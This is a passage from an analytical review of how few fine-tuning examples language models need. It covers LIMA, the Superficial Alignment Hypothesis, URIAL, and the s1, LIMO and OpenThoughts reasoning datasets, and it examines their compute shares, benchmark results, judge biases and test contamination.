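Zhou and colleagues wanted varied prompts but responses in one consistent style. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The last column is the number of examples multiplied by their average length.

| Source | Examples | Average prompt, tokens | Average response, tokens | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
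| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 128,000 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 130,000 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 365,000 |
| Reddit, creative writing | 150 | 34 | 274 | 46,000 |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a set of language tasks | 50 | 236 | 92 | 16,000 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 40 | 334 | 75,000 |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. The researchers took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer to each only if it scored at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and answers that used the first person or referred to other answers. They used the titles of wikiHow articles as prompts and the text of the articles as responses. They picked the Reddit examples by hand, because Reddit users often vote for jokes over useful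 answers.

The researchers wrote some of the answers themselves, usually acknowledging the question before answering it. They also included 13 harmful requests, with responses that refused at least part of each request and explained why.

### LIMA's compute share

The totals in the table add up to about 760,000 tokens, which agrees with the paper's rounded figure of 750,000. Training made 15 passes through the data, so the model processed about 11.25 million tokens. LLaMA 65B's pretraining used 1.4 trillion, according to *From Words to Watts* (2023), a study of the energy that language models use. The compute share is therefore

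11.25 million ÷ 1.4 trillion ≈ 0.0008%

LIMA's full fine-tuning run took about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 5.5 × 10²³ for pretraining. The researchers chose a checkpoint from between the 5th and 10th passes through the data, so fine-tuning the final model took only 0.0003% to 0.0005% of the pretraining compute.

LIMA selected the final checkpoint by hand, using 50 extra prompts, because loss was misleading. As training went on, the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT's ratings of the model's answers went up. The scaling laws for transfer are based on loss, so they may be a poor guide to this kind of fine-tuning.

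Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the mental effort of constructing the examples, which would be hard to scale up. The compute share doesn't include this effort.

### The preference test

The researchers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by members of the team. Other team members had written training prompts, but the two groups had been in close contact, and the researchers acknowledge that this led to some shared assumptions. Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example with a related format.

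Crowd workers saw a prompt and two answers from different models. They were told to imagine that they needed help with the question and had a super-intelligent AI assistant. They could mark either answer as significantly better, or neither. On a sample of 50 comparisons, pairs of crowd workers had an agreement score of 82%, which gave half credit when only one of them chose "neither".

The headline results combine LIMA's wins with ties. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, gives wins and losses separately. The last column below leaves out ties.

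| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or preferred | LIMA's share of wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 67% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 56% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 31% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 24% |

Judges rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and GPT-4's equal to or better than LIMA's in 82%. Both figures include the same ties. When the judges had a preference, they chose GPT-4 about three times as often as LIMA, so the 43% makes the two models seem closer than they were. Bard also won more comparisons than LIMA did, so LIMA's 58% against Bard is more misleading, because it sounds like a win. A tie means only that the judge saw no significant difference, not that the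 answers were equally good.

LIMA beat DaVinci003 on roughly 132 prompts and lost on 105. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so it is plausible but not certain that LIMA is better. DaVinci003 also started from a different base model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. LIMA's base model was strong for its time, and *LLaMA* (2023) describes it as competitive with PaLM 540B, the model behind the largest Minerva.

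Alpaca 65B is the fairest comparison, because Zhou and colleagues made it by fine-tuning the same base model on 52,000 examples. LIMA, trained on only 1,000, won twice as often as Alpaca. But Alpaca's creators had generated their examples automatically, so the result shows that a small, carefully chosen dataset can beat a large, automatically generated one. We can't tell from it whether 52,000 carefully chosen examples would have been better still.

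The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that 6 did not do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, 4 answers failed and 9 were excellent, which suggests LIMA could handle unfamiliar kinds of requests.

### Quality, variety and quantity

To find out what made the dataset work, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on other sets of examples. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five answers to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

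- *Quality:* training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers gave a score 0.5 points higher than training on 2,000 unfiltered ones.
- *Variety:* the filtered Stack Exchange data also gave a significantly higher score than 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer a "how to" question.
- *Quantity:* repeatedly doubling the Stack Exchange data, up to 16 times the original amount, did not improve the score.

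The test of variety is the least convincing, since the two websites differ in more than the range of their questions. The plateau in quantity is more striking, but the grading scale may partly explain it. A score of 6 calls for headings, bullet points or numbered lists, while a detailed and insightful answer with poor organisation gets a 5. A model can learn to write lists from a few examples, and after that the scale can measure little further improvement. The researchers also used at least 2,000 examples in these tests because training the smaller model on 1,000 was less stable, so even their own results don't establish 1,000 as a general threshold.

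A few examples of the right kind still made a large difference to the 65-billion-parameter model. The original dataset contained only single exchanges, and LIMA lost track of the request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers added 30 dialogues and trained a new version from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Separately, adding six examples with detailed formatting requirements greatly improved answers that needed a complex structure, such as marketing plans.

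### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Thirty dialogues are too few to teach a model how conversation works, so Zhou and colleagues argue that it must have learned this in pretraining. They generalise the argument as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which combines three claims:

- A model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining.
- Alignment teaches the model which of the formats it already knows to use with people.
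- A small set of examples is therefore enough.

One claim can be true while the other is false. A model might have learned all the arithmetic it needs from general text and still need 10,000 worked solutions before it applies that arithmetic reliably. The word "capabilities" is also ambiguous, because it could mean what a model can do with an ordinary prompt or what it could do with the best possible one.

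In 2025, LIMO and s1 applied the idea to step-by-step reasoning. The evidence from general assistants is strongest for the claim about format and weakest for the claim that few examples are enough.

### Which words alignment changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined what alignment changes by comparing the chat version of Llama 2 7B with its base model. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts. At each position in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Results were similar for two other pairs of models in which the second had been aligned with supervised fine-tuning alone.

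The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one example about a dog breed, every token in the breed's name and size was also the base model's top-ranked token. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

This is good evidence that alignment mainly changes style in ordinary conversation. It is weaker evidence about ability, because the base model was given the chat model's answer up to each token and only had to match the next one, not produce the whole answer itself. In mathematics, a solution can be wrong even if it differs from a correct one in only one token out of 100.

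Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three example answers in the prompt, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The table shows the average scores.

| Model | Base model, simple prompt | Base model with URIAL | Developer's fine-tuned version |
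| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

On this measure, even LIMA's 1,000 examples look like more than a strong base model needs. But the graders may also have rewarded style. With ordinary example answers in the prompt and no description of an assistant, Llama 2 7B scored 3.56 for factual accuracy. With URIAL it scored 4.16, although its knowledge was the same. The new style may have helped the model recall facts better, or it may have led GPT-4 to rate the same facts as more accurate.

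The open models remained weak at mathematics and code with URIAL, and Lin and colleagues say these subjects may still require fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can have large side effects even when it uses a small share of the compute. In earlier work that the paper cites, fine-tuning Llama 13B on one set of instructions lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. Another dataset lowered its score on a set of reasoning tasks from 36.9 to 2.8.

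### Style without accuracy

The LessWrong post mainly criticises Zhou and colleagues for publishing no results from standard benchmarks. Preference ratings don't show whether LIMA could pass an exam or write working code. The post also criticises the safety test, in which LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, because the researchers did not run these prompts on the other models for comparison. One commenter called the critique overstated, arguing that human judgement is generally better than most benchmarks, which can have leaked answers or badly written questions. This is a fair reason to use human ratings, but it doesn't justify relying on them alone.

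In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of test and got conflicting results. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared. Crowd workers compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, and rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal or better. But on benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and code, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

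The imitation models had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, while the model with the most fine-tuning did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model's answer to a machine learning question had the same structure as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong. A crowd worker who doesn't know the subject could easily miss the error.

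Training on task-specific data did help. The researchers had ChatGPT write roughly 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of the Natural Questions benchmark. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on that benchmark.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Questions similar to the test | 22 | 27 |

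ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed 7 points of the 11-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Six thousand questions are unlikely to contain most of the test's answers, so the model probably learned to recall what it already knew and to state it briefly. The test counts only exact matches, so long conversational answers may also explain part of the drop in the middle row.

Gudibande and colleagues accept that capabilities come mainly from pretraining, and found that a larger base model helped far more than additional conversations. Their results therefore support one part of the hypothesis but undermine LIMA's evidence for it. If people rate a model highly even when its accuracy hasn't improved, high ratings don't show that the model already had the underlying ability.

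### Tasks that improve with more examples

LIMA's creators did not test their dataset on benchmarks, but Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) later did so in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a single task, either GSM8K or SubQA, which consists of factual questions that take several steps to answer. They also had GPT-4o choose the better answer, using the same instructions as the LIMA study.

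| Measure | Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | Fine-tuned on the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, correct answers | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GSM8K, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| SubQA, correct answers | 21% | 36% |
| SubQA, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA model, which was usually wrong. The task model answered 46.5% of the questions correctly and the LIMA model 14.7%, so the task model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8%. GPT-4o did not choose the LIMA answer on only 15.6% of the questions, so it preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16.2% (31.8 − 15.6). On SubQA, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so the problem depends on the task. *MisMo*, by Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, also reports that language models have strong biases when they act as judges.

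Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples from 100 to as many as 10,000, using several Llama and Mistral models and four kinds of task. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, for instance, 16 times as many examples would double the accuracy. The formula can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%, but within this range the researchers found steady gains in mathematics, code and multi-step questions. Results for following instructions were less regular. Zhou and colleagues had found a plateau over a 16-fold increase, but they measured the general helpfulness of answers, and that may saturate long before accuracy does.

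The researchers then used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors nearly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data. To show that reasoning drove the improvement, they report that the total number of errors in mathematics tracked reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (0.93). The continued fall in reasoning errors is much better evidence than that difference, which means little with only four dataset sizes.

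The additional examples may still only make existing skills more reliable. Larger and better base models stayed ahead after fine-tuning, which fits the claim that capabilities come from pretraining. But in these experiments, 1,000 examples were not enough to train a model to solve mathematics problems. DeepSeekMath's large gain from supervised fine-tuning supports the same conclusion.

Knowledge is harder to test, because general text already contains so much of it. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. They found that a model could learn these facts in fine-tuning, and that it used them better if it had first been trained on multi-step questions. That earlier training alone, before the model saw any of the news, raised accuracy on direct questions from 8% to 32%. Its data contained no recent events, so the rise must come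 from better use of what the model had already learned, or from better guessing.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Later researchers have tried to define "superficial" precisely. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns its internal calculations into next-token probabilities. Changing this layer alone made a model safer and less toxic, but left a gap on GSM8K and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The choice of the last layer is somewhat arbitrary, though, since a small change elsewhere might have closed the gap.

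Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, instead ask how much information someone must add to a model. They define the complexity of a task T at a score δ, given a model θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches that score:

C(T, δ | θ) = the smallest length of P such that P, using θ, scores at least δ

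The program can contain a prompt, training examples, or a small set of new parameters. The hypothesis is then that a short program with access to a pretrained model is enough for many difficult tasks.

If the model predicts a text well, the program can store the text in few bits and use the model to decompress it. A token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. LIMA's dataset would take about 190 kilobytes, less than many photographs, if its tokens averaged 2 bits each under the base model. The definition ignores the effort of finding the program, so it doesn't measure compute or labour.

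No method can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded the best score at each length. On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without a program. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. The best programs at short lengths were mostly prompts. A program about 275 times as long, at 151 kilobytes, raised the score to 78.4%, and the longest programs added little more.

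So most of the improvement came from a tiny amount of information, which is good support for the hypothesis in this form. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Raghavendra's team that a task may be superficial at a score of 72% but require far more information to reach a higher one. That resolves much of the disagreement but makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Vergara-Browne's team sets no maximum program length or minimum score for calling a task superficial, because they see no principled way to choose these limits.

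Their comparison with fully post-trained models suggests that more than format is involved. The best program for the base version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was about 6 gigabytes and reached 58.4% on GSM8K. The developer's post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved it. The researchers interpret the results mainly as easier access to abilities from pretraining, but no method they tried on the base model closed the 24-point gap. The developer's training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

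### Why LIMA has no compute-equivalent gain

Calculating a CEG for LIMA would require scores from plain LLaMA models as a baseline. Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA only with other assistants, not with its own base model, so both the CEG and the size of the gain from the 1,000 examples are unknown.

Lin and colleagues' scores show how such an estimate could go wrong. With a simple prompt, Llama 2's average score rose from 2.90 at 7 billion parameters to 3.33 at 70 billion, a tenfold increase in compute. URIAL, which uses three examples in a prompt and no training, raised the smaller model's score by 1.43 points. The straight-line method then gives a CEG of 10^(1.43/0.43), or about 2,100. That figure is absurd as a measure of ability, and it is so high only because making a base model larger doesn't turn it into an assistant, so its score rises little with scale.

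LIMA's preference scores would have the same problem, because they measure how much people like the answers to general requests. A benchmark with right and wrong answers would work better. The researchers fine-tuned at least three of LLaMA's four sizes, so they could have compared them on such a benchmark, but they didn't publish a comparison.

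## Small and large datasets for teaching step-by-step reasoning

In experiments by Raghavendra and colleagues, models kept getting better at mathematics as the number of examples grew into the thousands. In early 2025, two teams reported that 1,000 examples or fewer could be enough for much harder mathematics if each included a long, detailed solution. These solutions, called reasoning traces, often run to thousands of words and include checks, doubts and second attempts. A third team then trained on up to 1.2 million traces, and most of its scores were still rising at the largest size.

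The two small projects are s1 and LIMO ("Less Is More for Reasoning"). Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

### How s1 and LIMO chose their examples

For s1, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources, most of them competition mathematics. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The team then reduced the pool to 1,000 in three steps:

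1. They dropped questions with technical errors or bad formatting, which left 51,581.
2. They removed every question that the 7- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could already solve, which left 24,496.
3. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by subject. They then repeatedly picked a subject at random and a question from it, favouring questions with long traces.

The team let 384 examples skip the last two steps because it considered their sources especially good. The examples were older questions from AIME (a competition for strong American high-school students), questions from the science test GPQA, and MATH problems with long traces. The team tested s1 on other questions from the same three sources, so more than a third of the dataset was practice on the kinds of question in the tests.

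For *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817. They first removed problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. Stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, then tried the rest, and the team kept only those they usually got wrong. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models. The team kept solutions with correct answers, clear steps and frequent checking. The s1 team was less strict about answers, and Claude later judged only 53.6% of its 1,000 solutions correct.

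### Training cost and scores

The s1 dataset contains 4.7 million tokens, and training made five passes through it, or 23.5 million tokens. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Training on s1 therefore used about 0.00013% as much compute as pretraining, less than half of LIMA's share. It took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

LIMO's examples could be at most 16,384 tokens long, so one pass through all 817 takes at most 13.4 million tokens. Even 20 passes would keep the share below 0.002%.

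The table shows scores before and after fine-tuning. AIME24 is the 2024 competition, MATH500 is a sample from MATH, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | Problems | s1, before → after | s1 with forced longer thinking | LIMO, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME24 | 30 | 26.7% → 50.0% | 56.7% | 16.5% → 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.0% → 92.6% | 93.0% | 79.4% → 94.8% |
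| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 49.0% → 56.6% | 59.6% | 48.0% → 66.7% |

The two papers' scores for the same model before training differ by 10 points on AIME24. s1 used a single attempt per problem and LIMO averaged 16, so LIMO's lower figure is probably more reliable.

LIMO's abstract reports a rise from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME24 and an average improvement of 40.5 points across ten tests. Both figures compare LIMO with a version of Qwen2.5 that the team had fine-tuned on 100,000 solutions from another dataset, NuminaMath, which made the model worse. Compared with the original Qwen2.5, LIMO's average was 22.9 points higher, at 72.8% rather than 49.9%. That is still a large gain, and it extends to tests in Chinese, although the training data contained no Chinese problems.

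These results don't give a usable CEG. Muennighoff and colleagues note that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 generally matches or beats the 72-billion-parameter version on mathematics. So, as with Codex, there is no upward trend to extrapolate.

### Fine-tuning and longer thinking

The extra column for s1 shows the effect of "budget forcing", which makes the model reason for longer. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", then counted again after the added "Wait" and found three.

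On AIME24, the original model solved 8 problems, the fine-tuned model 15, and the fine-tuned model with budget forcing 17. Fine-tuning accounts for 7 of the 9 additional problems solved, nearly all of the improvement on MATH500, and about 70% of the improvement on GPQA Diamond.

But fine-tuning works partly by making the model think for longer, and s1 wrote about 7,000 tokens of reasoning per AIME24 problem even without budget forcing. Thinking time alone can greatly change the scores of a model that can use it. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) raised Claude 3.7's AIME24 score from 18.0% to 51.3% without any training, by allowing it up to about 63,000 tokens of thought.

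Generating more text isn't enough to bring Qwen2.5 up to s1's level, however. The s1 team gave the original model up to 64 attempts per problem and took the most common answer, and it still scored below s1. They also trained a version on traces cut off at 4,096 tokens, which rarely included the final answer. That version generated about 21,000 thinking tokens per AIME24 problem and scored only 30.0%. The complete examples seem to have taught the model to use its working well and to finish. The user has to supply extra computation for every question, which the compute share leaves out.

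### Selected and random examples

Muennighoff and colleagues repeated the training with other selections from the same pool. They limited thinking to about 30,000 tokens here, so the first row differs slightly from the results above.

| Training data | AIME24 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 random examples | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
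| 1,000 examples spread evenly over subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

Even random examples produced about three-quarters of the gain on MATH500. Selection mattered more on AIME24, where the model trained on selected examples solved four more problems than the one trained on random examples. Some of that advantage may come from the past AIME questions among the 384 special examples. Such questions made up 1.5% of the full pool, so a random sample would contain about 15.

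Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for the selected 1,000, and the researchers conclude that it offers no substantial gain. But their 95% interval for AIME24 runs from 13 points worse than the selected set to 20 points better. The interval for MATH500 is within about 3 points of zero, but a score of 93% left little room to improve. The experiment shows that 1,000 examples can improve a model a lot, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable benefit from the other 58,000 on hard problems.

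Ye and colleagues tested what makes an example useful. They sorted solutions to 500 problems into five levels of quality, judging how well each solution explained and checked its steps. Training on the best level gave an AIME24 score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. In another experiment, DeepSeek-R1 wrote solutions to three sets of 500 problems of increasing difficulty, and training on harder problems raised the AIME24 score by 16 points, to 51.5%. The hardest set consisted of past AIME questions, so similarity to the test could explain some of this. But the same set also gave the best score on MATH500, even though the two easier sets came from MATH and should have had the advantage there.

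### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

Both teams argue that the model could already reason and that the examples only activated this ability. This extends the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis from conversation to mathematics. The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who fine-tuned an older model of the same size, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. The newer Qwen2.5 scored higher on both tests before any fine-tuning on the examples. The team attributes the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code.

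So the 817 examples can't replace what a model learns earlier, but an experiment by Guha and colleagues suggests that such examples teach a model how to work through a problem. The team took 12,000 examples and cut out passages where the model reconsidered its work, such as those starting with "wait", which shortened the average trace from 11,600 tokens to about 300. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 15.0% on AIME24 before any fine-tuning, 34.0% after training on the full traces, and 5.0% after training on the shortened ones. Both sets used the same questions, so the questions alone can't explain the gain from the full traces. However, the shortened set also contained far less text, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reconsidering from that of the rest of the working.

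The model most likely learns the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples teach it habits such as trying a second method and checking a result. Whether those habits count as a new skill depends partly on how "skill" is defined. The same examples help a weaker model far less, which matters more for estimating what a small dataset can do.

### OpenThoughts: up to 1.2 million examples

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, most of them with 31,600 examples. They then used the best recipe to produce 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. An open model, QwQ-32B, wrote 16 solutions to each question, so the 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has less than a quarter as many parameters as the model behind s1 and LIMO.

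The training processed about 70 billion tokens, at 11,600 tokens per example and five passes over the data. That is roughly 0.4% of the number of tokens used to pretrain Qwen2.5, or about 3,000 times the share used for s1.

The mathematics average in the table covers AIME24, MATH500 and AMC23, a set of 40 easier competition problems. LiveCodeBench contains problems from programming websites.

| Training examples | AIME24 | MATH500 | Mathematics average | LiveCodeBench |
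| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.0% | 70.8% | 46.3% | 36.2% |
| 31,600, mathematics only | – | – | 71.6% | – |
| 100,000, mixed | 54.3% | 89.0% | 76.7% | 43.7% |
| 1.2 million, mixed | 69.0% | 90.0% | 84.2% | 64.5% |

The first 31,600 examples produced about two-thirds of the total gain in mathematics. Increasing the data twelvefold from 100,000 examples added 7.5 points to the average score. The AIME24 score still rose by 15 points with this increase, while the MATH500 score had nearly stopped improving. In code, most of the gain came after 100,000 examples, but the score had dipped temporarily at that point, as it did on the team's other code tests.

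Guha and colleagues also trained on smaller samples, starting from 316 examples. Scores generally rose with dataset size, but there were dips and jumps that repeated training and testing didn't fully explain. Models trained on their data also outperformed those trained on the LIMO set and an updated s1 set across the sizes they compared. More data didn't raise scores on every test. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the model's score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%.

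The lower end of this curve may understate what 1,000 examples can do. With the team's settings for that size, a model goes through the examples seven times in batches of 96, or about 73 parameter updates. The s1 model had 315. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for a fixed number of updates, repeating a smaller set of long traces works substantially better than using a larger set. Some of the benefit of 1.2 million examples could therefore come from longer training. But Guha and colleagues tuned their settings for each range of dataset sizes, so a very large distortion is less likely.

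### Why both results can hold

Model size explains much of the apparent conflict. Bespoke Labs, a data company, published a set of 17,000 reasoning traces in January 2025. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 14.3% on AIME24, no better than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without that training, while a 32-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 63.3%. Similarly, *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on LIMO's examples in several ways, and the model's AIME24 scores stayed between 2.5% and 9.2%.

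More data can partly make up for a weaker starting point. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 of their examples, its MATH500 score rose from 43.2% to 83.8%. The Qwen1.5 model trained on LIMO's 817 examples reached only 60.4%, despite having four times as many parameters. The two models differ in other ways, but Llama's gain shows that a large dataset can greatly improve a model that starts out poor at mathematics.

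The benefit of training on more than 1,000 examples is harder to establish for 32-billion-parameter models. DeepSeek trained one on 800,000 examples, and Muennighoff and colleagues list its AIME24 score as 72.6% in one comparison and 58.3% in a later one. The updated version of s1, still trained on 1,000 examples, scored 56.7%. DeepSeek's model, with 800 times more data, therefore scored about 16 points higher by the first figure and 1.6 points higher by the second.

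LIMO's comparison with a larger dataset has the same weakness. Ye and colleagues' base model, fine-tuned on 114,000 examples from an earlier OpenThoughts release, averaged 70.4% on AIME24, AMC23 and MATH500, against 81.3% for LIMO. But the OpenThoughts team reports 83.7% on these tests for its own 32-billion-parameter model trained on that release. Differences in training settings or scoring could explain the gap between the two results. For another OpenThoughts model, changing the program that extracts the final answer raised the score on AIME25, the 2025 competition, from 31.3% to 44.0%. The claim that 817 examples beat 100,000 therefore needs more support than one team's comparison.

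The evidence is consistent with large early gains followed by smaller ones. A strong 32-billion-parameter model gets much of its improvement from the first 1,000 examples. A 7-billion-parameter model needs tens of thousands, and it keeps improving on difficult problems with up to a million.

### The work behind a small dataset

Creating a set of 1,000 examples can take far more computation than training on it. The average trace in s1's pool was 3,600 tokens long, so Gemini generated over 200 million tokens, of which the team used fewer than 5 million. Google hasn't published Gemini's size, but if it were the same size as the student model, generating the traces would have taken three times as much compute as the fine-tuning, even though generating a token takes only a third as many operations as training on one. The team also ran two Qwen models on about 50,000 questions to identify and remove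 the easy ones.

LIMO's filtering probably took much more computation. If the small mathematics model tried 10 million problems once each and wrote 500 tokens per attempt, it would have used 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 15 times as many as s1's whole training run. This estimate excludes the stronger models' attempts.

The choice of teacher also has a large effect. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's for the same 1,000 questions. The score on AIME25 rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and adding "Wait" no longer helped. Guha and colleagues got 40.0% on AIME24 with traces from Claude 3.7 and 56.7% with traces from R1. Stronger models aren't always better teachers. QwQ-32B does worse than R1 on several tests, yet training on its solutions produced the better student in all three subjects.

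The compute share of 0.00013%, like Orca's, leaves out the teacher's own training, which for R1 included large-scale reinforcement learning. It therefore doesn't measure the compute needed to create the ability from nothing.

Some of the filtering could take less compute. In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) select examples by how well a slightly altered copy of the student model predicts the first part of each trace. A high loss on the first 100 tokens reliably indicates a difficult problem, so no strong model has to grade the whole pool. Their method beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% and used 91% fewer tokens. Someone still has to write the traces.

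The largest hidden input is the mathematics in pretraining. Ye and colleagues report that Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens in total, while Llama 3 used 3.7 trillion for mathematical reasoning alone. When the added training is expressed as a share of total compute, all of this mathematics counts as general pretraining. The added training therefore looks tiny partly because the developer had already trained the model on a great deal of mathematics.

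### Contaminated tests and tests with 30 problems

Qwen2.5 may also have seen some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version of the model, the first 60% of each MATH500 question and asked for the rest. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the questions, which is too many to explain by guessing. It did the same for 20% of AIME24 questions. The Qwen3 models showed similar signs. Switching to another model family doesn't remove the problem, because *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found evidence of MATH and GSM8K problems in the pretraining data of Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Falcon3 models.

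Contamination raises scores both before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the gain, though it would if longer reasoning also helped the model recall solutions it had seen. AIME25 is a cleaner test because it took place after Qwen2.5's release. LIMO scored 44.6% on it, about 12 points below its AIME24 score, and s1 fell from 50.0% on AIME24 to 26.7%. Harder questions may explain some of the drop, since R1 also lost about 10 points. Still, the OpenThoughts recipe raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME25, so most of that improvement can't come from remembering old test questions.

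Each of the two AIME tests has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on small and larger mathematics tests and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most instability on AIME24. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), single runs of a later version of LIMO on AIME25 ranged from 33% to 70%, with a mean of 54%. Almost any comparison in this section based on one AIME run could change by several problems.

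For example, Guha and colleagues averaged s1's AIME24 score over repeated attempts and got 35.0% instead of 50.0%. If the original model scored 16.5%, the LIMO team's average, s1's gain would be 18.5 points instead of 23.3. That is still an improvement, but the two-problem benefit of budget forcing is well within the noise.

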